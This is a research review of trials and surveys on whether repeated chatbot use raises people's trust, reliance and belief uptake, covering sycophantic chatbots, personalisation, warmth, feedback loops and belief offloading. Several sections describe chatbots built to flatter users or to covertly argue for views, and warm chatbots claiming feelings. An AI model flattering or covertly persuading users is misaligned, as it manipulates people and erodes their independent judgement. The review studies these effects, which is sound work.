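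These results don't support the hope that a chatbot can teach people to detect misinformation simply by asking questions. But other brief lessons often fail too. Jaidka and colleagues cite an hour-long, in-person course in India that didn't measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. In these two experiments, only the Indian result suggests that the chatbot made people worse at this skill, rather than just failing to teach it.

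## Randomised trials of chatbot use over several weeks

Random assignment is the best available test of whether repeated chatbot use makes people readier to accept a chatbot's answers. When chance decides who uses a chatbot for several weeks, large groups start out much alike, so researchers can separate the effect of use from earlier differences between people. Surveys cannot do this because trusting people may simply use chatbots more.

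Most trials, however, give everyone a chatbot and randomise only how it behaves, such as how agreeable it is. Suppose willingness to follow advice rises from 4.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale with an agreeable chatbot, and from 4.0 to 4.3 with a neutral one. Random assignment shows that agreeableness added 0.2 points, but it does not explain the 0.3 points that both groups gained. As with the four-week fact-checking study, explaining that shared gain would require a comparison group that uses no chatbot or uses one much less.

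### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

In May 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues published research on AI and close relationships that included a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned each participant to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Participants with a chatbot had four conversations a week, 12 in total. They chose from 16 topics involving questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm.

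All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and did not retain conversations after they ended. GPT-4o tends to validate people even without instructions, so the researchers used a second pass to remove validating phrases from the neutral chatbot's replies. The challenging chatbot pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.19). The ratings measure whom participants would rather ask for advice, so they do not show that anyone believed more of what the chatbot told them.

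The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, which looks more like a quick response to the chatbot's manner than a habit that builds up with use. The trial cannot show how far people moved from where they started, because the question before the trial was about AI chatbots in general and the weekly question was about the assigned one. The group without a chatbot took only the first and last surveys, so it can't be compared with the other groups week by week.

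Ibrahim and colleagues then estimated how much of the 0.37 points each of several other ratings could account for. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59%, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good afterwards for 34%. These add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. Greater certainty did not account for the preference. However, the researchers randomised only the chatbot's manner, so some people may have said that it understood them because they already preferred it.

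The trial's closest measure of belief revision was certainty, or how strongly people held their views. Participants were more certain after talking to the agreeable chatbot than after the challenging one, but no more certain than after the neutral one. Similarly, in the single-sitting number puzzle, contradiction lowered confidence much more than agreement raised it. Over the trial's three weeks, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly.

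People with the agreeable chatbot were also more willing to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other two chatbots' advice. This willingness, a form of trust, did not grow over the 12 sessions. Of the ratings participants gave after each session, only the feeling of being understood increased.

Several other outcomes hardly differed between the agreeable and neutral groups. Intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that one might be wrong, differed by 0.01 standard deviations. This score should have fallen if three weeks of agreement had made people less open to correction. However, it measures how people describe themselves, not how they respond to a correction. Participants with the agreeable chatbot were a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) but spent as much time with other people. Participants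 who had trusted AI advice more at the start were no more affected on the main outcomes.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in September, tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it remembers them. The analysis covers 992 people, who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The trial lasted only five consecutive days, so it provides evidence about repeated use but not about use over several weeks. One version of the chatbot received no information about its users, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

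The researchers measured over-reliance once, on the last day. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and earned 10 cents for each valid one, plus $2 if all were valid. They could copy from 20 ready-made AI suggestions, ten of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Over-reliance was the number of impossible suggestions a person copied.

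Personalisation made no reliable difference to how many impossible suggestions people copied. Compared with the group whose chatbot had no information about them, people copied 0.12 more if their chatbot had memories and 0.17 more if it had a profile. The data rule out an increase of much more than half a suggestion in either group. People whose chatbot had memories copied about 0.5 more valid suggestions, but this comparison was exploratory.

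The task is a weak test of over-reliance. One of the "impossible" uses was replacing a compass needle, but a straightened steel paperclip works quite well as one if you magnetise it. The suggestions also had nothing to do with relationships, so people who had come to trust the chatbot's personal advice may have seen no reason to trust it about paperclips. Everyone did the task only once, so it cannot show whether over-reliance changed during the week.

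The trial measured advice uptake by asking participants after each session whether they would act on that day's advice, on a scale from 1 to 7. This measures trust through stated intentions and does not show whether participants followed the advice. On the first day, ratings were 0.34 points lower with the memory version and 0.39 points lower with the profile version than with the ordinary chatbot. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions on how to personalise replies may have caused its lower ratings.

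Ratings then rose by about 0.08 points a day with the ordinary chatbot, or roughly a third of a point by the fifth day. They rose by a further 0.05 points a day with the profile version, which closed about half of the original gap:

−0.39 + 4 × 0.05 = −0.19

The general rise in readiness to act on advice is the result that bears on repeated use, but random assignment does not explain it. If everyone discussed the topics in the listed order, they began by imagining an ideal relationship and ended by planning a difficult conversation, a topic on which a chatbot can offer much more practical advice. Readiness to act on advice did not rise in the three-week trial, where people chose their own topics, so the order of topics is a plausible explanation for the increase over five days.

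Participants also found the chatbot more competent and useful each day and felt closer to it, whichever version they had. After adjusting for their initial ratings, they were 0.62 points more comfortable, on a 7-point scale, asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend. Akbulut and colleagues interpret this as a loss of comfort with human advisers in two of the three groups, but participants might instead have become more comfortable with the chatbot. This question, too, had changed from being about chatbots in general to being about the one they had just used for five days.

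People's intentions to follow advice may not match what they do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,302 British participants two to three weeks after a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies. Personalisation raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, whereas in the five-day trial it lowered people's intentions at first. Because about three in four participants reported following the advice after one conversation, a similar rate among long-term users would not be evidence of a habit.

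### Reliance and beliefs about AI over four weeks

The best evidence that reliance can grow comes from a larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). About 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

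Once a week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they wished they could consult the AI between sessions, and that they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. The study measured reliance as the average of these two ratings, which mixes preference with trust. This average was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

The subject of conversation mattered more. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot 7.2 points more than those who discussed policy. In the fourth week, the gap was 10.1 points. Participants were randomly assigned a subject, so repeated surveys or general boredom cannot easily explain why the gap widened. But a debate about policy offers little advice to act on, and the gap could have widened because the policy group lost interest.

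The growing gap in reliance does not seem to reflect growing usefulness. Relative to the policy group, helpfulness ratings from people who discussed personal matters fell by about 0.28 points per session, or about 5 points over the month. If these people had come to rely more on the chatbot's advice only because it kept proving useful, their ratings should have risen relative to the policy group's. However, people can act on advice without finding the latest conversation especially helpful.

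In the trial's first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. A one-day experiment would therefore have greatly overstated this preference.

Kirk and colleagues measured one belief, about AI itself. After four weeks, people who used warm chatbots scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 on questions about whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. The warm chatbots expressed emotions and claimed to have experiences, which participants might have taken as evidence. Most participants still believed that AI is not conscious.

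In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warm versions made no reliable difference to this belief. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change requires repeated conversations. But they questioned this group a month after the conversation, and the daily users right after their last one. One conversation might have had a similar effect that faded within the month. Participants were also not randomly assigned to have either one conversation or four weeks of conversations.

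### Opinions and trust in a longer trial

Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial of covert persuasion is the strongest test of whether chatbot use changes opinions on a subject other than AI. In its main part, the chatbot made passing remarks about basic income over several weeks, which had very little effect on people's opinions. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for such remarks later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings (1.87 against 0.78), but their opinions did not change any more than the others' did.

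A smaller test before the main trial had a clearer effect. For about a week in July 2026, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot. One group's chatbot was told to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the other group's gave a balanced account. In that week's survey, the first group's views were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the second's. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, 0.06 to 0.08 over the following weeks, and an unreliable 0.03 after about nine weeks.

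One of the five survey questions measured a factual belief, whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. Agreement was 0.19 standard deviations lower in the first group at the time, and still about 0.1 lower eight weeks later. This is better evidence of belief revision than the trials of personal advice provide. However, it only shows how long the effect of a brief episode lasted, so it doesn't tell us what repeated persuasion does, and the test was not preregistered.

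Trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first four weeks, before the main experiment began. It rose more than trust in AI generally, which suggests people were responding to this chatbot in particular, although there was no comparison group.

In the main trial, people whose chatbot covertly argued against their views were slightly more likely than other participants to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages. Users can apparently notice a slant without losing much trust, at least when the slant is mild.

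### More evidence on trust than on belief

The table sorts the main outcomes by what they measure and shows which of them changed over time.

| Trial | Outcome | What it measures | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Seeking advice from AI or from close others | Preference | Early difference that persisted |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Readiness to act on advice | Trust | No rise |
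| Ibrahim and colleagues | Certainty about one's own view | Strength of belief | Flat or slightly down |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Copying impossible suggestions | Trust, shown in behaviour | Measured once |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Readiness to act on advice | Trust | Rose in all groups |
| Kirk and colleagues | Reliance | Trust and preference | Gap between subjects widened |
| Kirk and colleagues | Whether AI is conscious | Belief | Measured once, after four weeks |
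| Velez and colleagues | Views on social media | Opinion and belief | Effect faded |
| Velez and colleagues | Trust in the chatbot | Trust | Rose before the main experiment |

Differences between randomly assigned groups mostly appeared early or faded. The main exception is the gap in reliance, which widened. Trust rose in groups where everyone used a chatbot, so the cause of the rise is uncertain. None of the trials gave people new evidence from another source and recorded how they responded, so they don't show whether weeks of use change how people revise their beliefs in general.

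### Drop-out

Trials that last for weeks lose participants, which matters most when one group loses more than another. If an irritating chatbot drives away everyone who distrusts AI, the remaining participants will look more trusting as a group even if nobody has changed their mind.

Drop-out was fairly low in these trials. About 10% of participants left the five-day trial early, and 9% left the four-week trial early. In the eight-week trial, 81% of each group answered the final survey. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a similar loss. Over 21 days, 28 of its 183 participants left, 16 of them from the group without a companion chatbot.

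In the three-week trial, 15.7% of people with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of those without one missed a survey. Ibrahim and colleagues report no reliable difference in drop-out, but the figures for that test are consistent with a comparison of only the three chatbot groups. Comparisons between agreeable and neutral chatbots are therefore more reliable than comparisons with no chatbot. The researchers also kept people with missing answers in the analysis, using a method that assumes the data they collected can explain whose answers are missing.

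Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five days, so sceptics dropping out partway cannot explain the rise in participants' ratings. But the result may not apply to people who would have found daily sessions tiresome.

### Other chatbots outside the trial

Participants can use other chatbots in their own time, and this can hide an effect. Suppose a month of daily use makes people accept 10 percentage points more false claims. If 40% of the group without a chatbot use their own every day anyway, the trial will find a difference of only 6 points:

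10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6

Trials that compare kinds of chatbot have a milder version of the same problem. Participants assigned a neutral chatbot may get plenty of agreement from ChatGPT outside the trial, which would shrink the difference between the neutral and agreeable groups.

Akbulut and colleagues checked whether outside use affected their results by adjusting for how often participants used AI chatbots, and the main results held. But participants reported their use before the first session, so the adjustment accounts for their usual habits, not for what they did during the five days. Velez and colleagues tried to reduce outside use by letting participants bring instructions and preferences from their usual AI to the new chatbot, which made switching easier.

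### Whether three weeks makes a habit

A trial can last several weeks but involve little chatbot use. In the four-week trial, participants had twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, which total less than three and a half hours. The five-day trial involved at most 100 minutes of conversation. In the eight-week trial, people whose chatbot argued covertly had about 65 conversations each, on subjects they chose, which is much closer to ordinary use.

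Repeating an activity also does not by itself make it a habit, which is something a person does without deciding to. The researchers paid participants to have these conversations and usually told them when to have them and what to discuss. The routine might have ended with the payments. To find out, researchers would need to stop paying and reminding people, then record whether they still consulted the chatbot and whether they checked its answers. The four-week trial came closest by asking about intentions. People with warm chatbots rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale.

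Many participants must also have had chatbot habits before they enrolled. Three more weeks add little to two years of daily ChatGPT use. A trial could instead randomly assign regular users either to give up chatbots for a month or to keep using them, then test how both groups judge new claims without AI. If years of use had weakened people's judgement, those who stopped might recover some of it, although the trial would miss any damage that lasted longer than the month.

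## Feedback loops between a person's beliefs and a system's answers

The trials above measured how chatbots influence their users. People can also influence chatbots, because developers train language models on human writing and on people's ratings of earlier answers. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, describes how human biases enter a chatbot through both. Suppose many people overestimate the danger of flying. A model trained on their writing may overstate the danger too, its readers may become a little more fearful, and the next model may learn from what those readers write.

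An error that passes back and forth between people and a system grows only when the system amplifies it by more than people discount it. Suppose people are wrong by 3 points, a system doubles the error to 6, and its readers adopt half of that. They are again wrong by 3 points. If they adopt two thirds, they are wrong by 4, and the error grows by a third each round. If the system only copies the error and readers adopt half, the error halves each round.

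### One trip round the loop

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured such loops in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53.1% of the time. That share fell from 56.7% in the first block of trials to 51.9% in the rest.

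Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it called 65.3% of new sets sad. The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy, as people had been right only 63% of the time. A network trained on unreliable labels can match more of them by favouring the more common answer. In an extreme test, the labels were random except that 53% were "sad", and the network called every set sad. When the labels were accurate except for the same slight bias towards "sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

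Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. The share of sets they called sad before seeing the network's answer rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last, so they were learning the bias, not just copying answers.

The error grew from 3.1 points to 11.4. The network multiplied it by five, and by the last block the second group had taken on about three quarters of the result. If the network had reproduced the original error without amplifying it, the same uptake would have left the second group with an error of 2.3 points. Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they stopped after one cycle and did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so any further growth is an extrapolation.

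They also varied who the partner was and who participants thought it was, with 50 people in each version.

| Source of the partner's answers | Label | Share judged sad, first to last block | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
| Network | Person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | Person | No reliable change (average 51.5%) | 11.3% |

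The label strongly affected whether people gave way, and both the label and the answers affected how much bias they learned. But the human partners called 54.8% of sets sad, which made them much less biased than the network. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people resist an equally biased person. When Glickman and Sharot labelled the human answers as AI, participants ended up almost exactly as biased as their partners.

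Another experiment shows that the same learning can also make people more accurate. With help from three simple algorithms, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points on average raised people's estimates by about 2 points. An algorithm that was always correct cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In follow-ups with 50 people each, both effects grew from block to block. People felt that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two had influenced them about equally.

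The only widely used system in the main experiments was the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for images of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. After seeing these images, participants asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. The rate did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

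None of these systems was a language model, and none produced reasons or fluent prose. Participants made hundreds of quick judgements rather than using a system for weeks, and Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted.

### What later experiments add

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a bias learned from an AI persists after the AI is removed. Participants sorted pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants then sorted another 25 samples without the AI. The third experiment, which 243 people completed in a single sitting of about 13 minutes, included a group that never had the AI.

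| Group | Errors on 60/40 samples, first phase | Errors on 60/40 samples, AI off for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |
| Had the AI, with a warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| Had the AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |

Participants took the final test without the AI, but straight after receiving its advice. Those who had used it without a warning kept making its mistake on an easy task. Both AI groups also showed the same bias on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never advised them about.

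Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this carry-over, because only the unwarned group did reliably worse than people who never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably once the AI was off. Their second experiment, with 198 participants, provides better evidence for warnings, because people who saw the warning made fewer errors overall.

Researchers have mostly studied one half of the loop at a time in language models. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that models copied a human bias about equally strongly whether a prompt described a study of more than 10,000 people or fewer than 50. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o and other models showed a larger bias than people did when judging competence from faces. This suggests that the models amplify the bias, though they were told to trust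 their instincts when unsure.

In the other half of the loop, where answers influence people, UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries tended to be more positive. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people mirrored a moderately biased system's racial preferences and resisted only when the bias was extreme. It also argues that such biases compound with each new generation of models. This may be true, but the hiring experiments measured the system's influence on people, not what later models learned from those people.

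Some multi-round experiments suggest the opposite. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises research in which people and AIs revised stories in networks. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks.

### How a whole group could settle on a false belief

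Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out mathematically when a loop would fix a group on a false belief. Imagine a group trying to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the weight of an ox. In each round:

1. Each person makes a new measurement, which is imprecise but right on average.
2. An AI collects everyone's current estimates and combines them, giving more weight to the more confident ones.
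3. Each person combines the AI's estimate with their own measurements in the same way.

If a person's own measurements have confidence p and the AI's estimate has confidence q, the person's new belief is:

new estimate = (p × own estimate + q × AI's estimate) / (p + q)

The person's new confidence is p + q, the sum of their own confidence and the AI's. This would be correct if the AI's estimate were independent evidence, but that estimate already includes the person's earlier one, so they count their old measurements twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

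Trust limits this inflation. Let a be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking it at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. With n users, each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by:

n × a × b

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4. After ten trips around the loop, the first measurements count as though people had made them about a million times. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon make almost no difference, and the group stays near wherever chance first put it. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25, old evidence fades, and the group converges on the truth. For 100 users, the threshold is a weight of 0.1 on each side, which makes the product 1.

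### Testing the model's assumptions

The proof shows only that the group will not settle on *exactly* the right number, so a "false" belief here can be one that is slightly off. Suppose each person's first measurement of the ox is typically wrong by 50 kg. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 measurements is typically wrong by about 5 kg. A group that settled on that average would be locked into a false belief, but its estimate would be better than nearly every member's first measurement. The danger is greater when people share the same mistake, because averaging does not remove it.

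The threshold also depends on how the AI combines beliefs. If each person's weight is fixed, a million users would need hardly any trust to become locked in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. If the AI reports only the average user's confidence, a is 1/n and the product is b. Lock-in then requires people to treat the AI as more reliable than its stated confidence implies, a much stricter condition than the weight of 0.1 in the earlier example.

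Everyone in the model also consults the same source. If 100 people with weights of 0.2 used ten separate AIs, ten people to each, the product would fall from 4 to 0.4 and the group would find the truth. Real chatbots come from several companies, but they may behave more like one source if they learn from similar text. If each person had a private AI, lock-in would require the person, the AI or both to give the other's view more weight than its stated confidence warrants, as a chatbot that readily agrees with its user might.

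People in the model get outside evidence at a steady rate, which is too slow to offset old evidence that keeps multiplying. Evidence would help if it lowered their trust in the AI, or if the AI got it from somewhere other than its users. Language models increasingly have the second kind in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but they have much less of it on moral and political questions.

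Qiu and colleagues also prove a version in which trust changes, provided that it changes slowly and the product stays above 1. They do not model people who lower their trust because the AI has been wrong. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people did this when they got feedback, but not reliably without it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, more than 80% of those with the AI noticed errors and put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but they still made many of its mistakes. It is therefore reasonable to assume that trust persists for claims people seldom see tested, but not for claims they can regularly check, such as weather forecasts.

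### Simulated believers and real chat records

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum and an "authority" that could see the group's opinions. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views. Opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

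The instructions made this outcome more likely. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, and they told the authority to choose one existing opinion. They also required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, which left the group little chance of settling in the middle. The simulation introduced no new evidence either, unlike the mathematical model.

Later simulations show how much convergence can come from the language model itself. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the variance of opinions fell by 70% to 86% over ten rounds in connected groups, but it also fell by 44% in matched runs without contact. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (2026), Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann had pairs of simulated speakers discuss 12 topics. Most of the six models drifted mainly towards their own default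 opinion, though for GPT and Grok the other speaker tended to matter more.

Simulated people also change their minds differently from real ones. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments. The models took neutral positions too often and changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. The lock-in simulation therefore shows that such a loop can make language models converge, but gives little evidence of whether or how quickly people would.

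Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages by how closely related the concepts were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop was narrowing people's ideas, diversity should have fallen over time, and fallen faster each time a newer model, trained on more recent human data, replaced an older one.

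The results were mixed. Diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model changes the researchers could test. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after model changes. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = .07).

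These records also contain no measure of belief. Someone who starts using a chatbot mostly to draft sermons will mention a narrower range of concepts without having changed any opinions. A new model may also attract different tasks, and nobody randomly assigned users to old or new versions. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

### Belief offloading

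A loop could do lasting harm if people kept the conclusions they had taken from a model. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, give a philosophical account of how this might happen, without new data. They define belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief. Saving a phone number on a device stores a fact, whereas a belief also guides what a person does and concludes next. They set three conditions:

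- **Dependence:** the person holds the belief at least partly because of the AI's answer.
- **Commitment:** the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Persistence:** the belief continues to guide the person later and in other situations.

In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a relatively expensive supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and comes to identify with its "posh" clientele, though their own values might have led them to the cheaper Aldi. If the chatbot had compared prices and quality and left the choice to the newcomer, they would have delegated the research but still formed their own belief about where to shop.

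The three conditions are less strict than they seem. Guingrich and colleagues first require all of them, but then allow that a case may qualify before the belief has persisted. More seriously, ordinary learning can meet all three. A student who learns from a teacher that smoking causes cancer and quits smoking for good has a belief that depends on the teacher, guides action and persists. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates and frames claims instead of just passing them on, but good teachers also generate and frame claims.

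The debunking conversations about conspiracy theories have the same problem. Their lasting effects meet the conditions of dependence and persistence, although people seem to have been responding to the chatbot's evidence. Vicente and Matute's participants are closer to offloading, because they repeated an AI's mistake after the AI was gone, despite having a clear rule that contradicted the mistake. But their mistakes were about the colour of cells, and the researchers followed them for only a few minutes.

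Guingrich and colleagues count it as offloading, rather than delegation, when someone maintains a belief on the basis of the system's continued approval. A better test would therefore measure people's beliefs when the system is no longer available. Researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots that argue for or against a new bypass in their town, and have other groups read the same arguments on a web page. A month later, they would ask people, without the chatbot, for their opinions and whether they would sign a petition. If 60% of those whose chatbot argued for the bypass supported it, against 45% of those whose chatbot argued against it, the chatbots' answers would have caused a 15-point difference that lasted a month.

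The researchers would then have each source reverse its position without giving a reason. People who had adopted the arguments should change their minds only a little, since an unexplained reversal is weak evidence. If the chatbot's users followed the reversal much more often than the web page's readers did, and could give few reasons for either view, their belief would have depended on the chatbot's agreeing with it. If the chatbot's users kept their original view and could defend it, they would have learned something from the chatbot, even if what they learned was false.

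## What frequent users report and what usage records show

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose the chatbot and usually set the tasks. Surveys and usage records come closer to ordinary life, including habits built up over months or years. But people decide how much to use a chatbot, so heavy and light users may have differed before they started using one.

### How many people use chatbots, and how far they trust them

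The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In August 2024, 33% of US adults said they had ever used one. That figure includes people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so regular use probably grew more than the two surveys suggest.

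In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a third of chatbot users reported using one several times a day or more. Of all users, 86% searched for information with chatbots and 42% asked them for medical advice. Some 58% thought chatbots made them better informed, and 10% thought the opposite.

Among adults who did not use chatbots, 45% gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason for not using them, and another 30% gave them as a minor reason. Users therefore probably trusted chatbots more than non-users did even before they started using them. A survey would find that users trust chatbots more even if using chatbots had no effect on trust.

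The AI summaries at the top of search results are harder to avoid, which makes them a better guide to changes in trust. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults saw them often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% a year earlier. In the full article, which Inland News Today (2026) reprinted, 58% of those who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, up from 53%. Only 7% trusted them a lot, and 41% had little or no trust in them. College graduates were slightly more trusting than others (63% against 56%).

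New viewers alone are unlikely to account for the rise in trust. About 74% of adults had seen the summaries in 2025 and 83% in 2026. If trust among the original 74% had stayed the same, the share of newcomers with some trust, t, would have to be:

(74 × 0.53 + 9 × t) / 83 = 0.58, so t ≈ 0.99

It is more likely that some existing viewers came to trust the summaries more. That trust may have been justified if the summaries had improved, but Pew asked for opinions and did not test whether the summaries were accurate.

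Getting news from chatbots is less common. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Of the people who ever got news this way, 57% said they at least sometimes saw information they thought was inaccurate. According to Plainspoke (2026), an AI-written newsletter with a human editor, 29% of them found it easy to tell what was true, 36% found it difficult and 34% were not sure. Many of these users doubt some of what they read, but the survey can't show how many false claims they accepted, because people can report only the errors they noticed or suspected.

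### Trust, use and reflection among students

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities to find out whether routine AI use goes with less careful thinking. Each student answered the seven-to-ten-minute survey once, between April and June 2025. Students rated statements about their trust in AI, their routine use of it for coursework, and three habits: reflection (keeping track of how well they understood something), the need to understand why things work, and critical thinking.

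Choudhuri and colleagues analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which has two parts. The first turns groups of questions into scores. No single question captures reflection, so the model combines several questions whose answers should rise and fall together, giving more weight to those that fit the group best. The researchers draw arrows between the scores in advance, and the second part estimates a number for each arrow, called a path coefficient.

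The coefficient from use to reflection was −0.66. This means that a student whose use was one standard deviation above average would, on the model's prediction, score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection. The coefficients were −0.41 for critical thinking and −0.21 for the need to understand. Students who trusted AI more also used it more, with a coefficient of 0.64. To estimate how far trust goes with lower reflection by way of greater use, one multiplies along the arrows:

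0.64 × (−0.66) ≈ −0.42

The published figure of −0.39 falls outside its plausible range of −0.54 to −0.45, and two other ranges have the wrong sign. These may only be misprints, but they are a reason for some caution about the exact numbers.

Something besides use probably connects trust in AI with reflection, although Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that trust affected the three habits entirely through use. They divided students into heavier and lighter users, and within each group, those who trusted AI more reported less reflection. If use were the only connection, there should have been little difference. The correlations between the scales, adjusted for measurement error, also suggest another connection. Ignoring signs, trust and use correlated at 0.725, and use and reflection at 0.806. If trust were linked to reflection only through use, trust and reflection should have correlated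 at about 0.725 × 0.806 = 0.58, but they correlated at 0.84. Less reflective students might, for example, be more willing to trust AI.

### Which came first

The data from Choudhuri and colleagues did not determine the direction of the effects in their model. They modeled AI use as affecting reflection because they theorize that handing work to AI weakens the habit of thinking. A model in which reflection affects use could account for the same correlation.

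Suppose that AI has no effect on students, and that 50 of 100 students are reflective. Reflective students like to work things out themselves, so only 15 of them use AI every day, compared with 35 of the others. A survey would still find that 30% of daily users are reflective, compared with 70% of the remaining students. This 40-point gap could easily be mistaken for harm caused by AI.

A third factor could also produce the pattern. A student with a part-time job and too many courses has less time to reflect and more reason to ask a chatbot. Some students may also be more willing than others to admit both that they lean on AI and that they don't think very hard about their coursework. The model controlled for students' enjoyment of technology, tolerance of risk and confidence with computers, but not for their workload or how reflective they were before they used AI.

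Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, and call for studies that follow students over time. They also suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which use weakens thinking habits and weaker habits lead to more use. If that is right, a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

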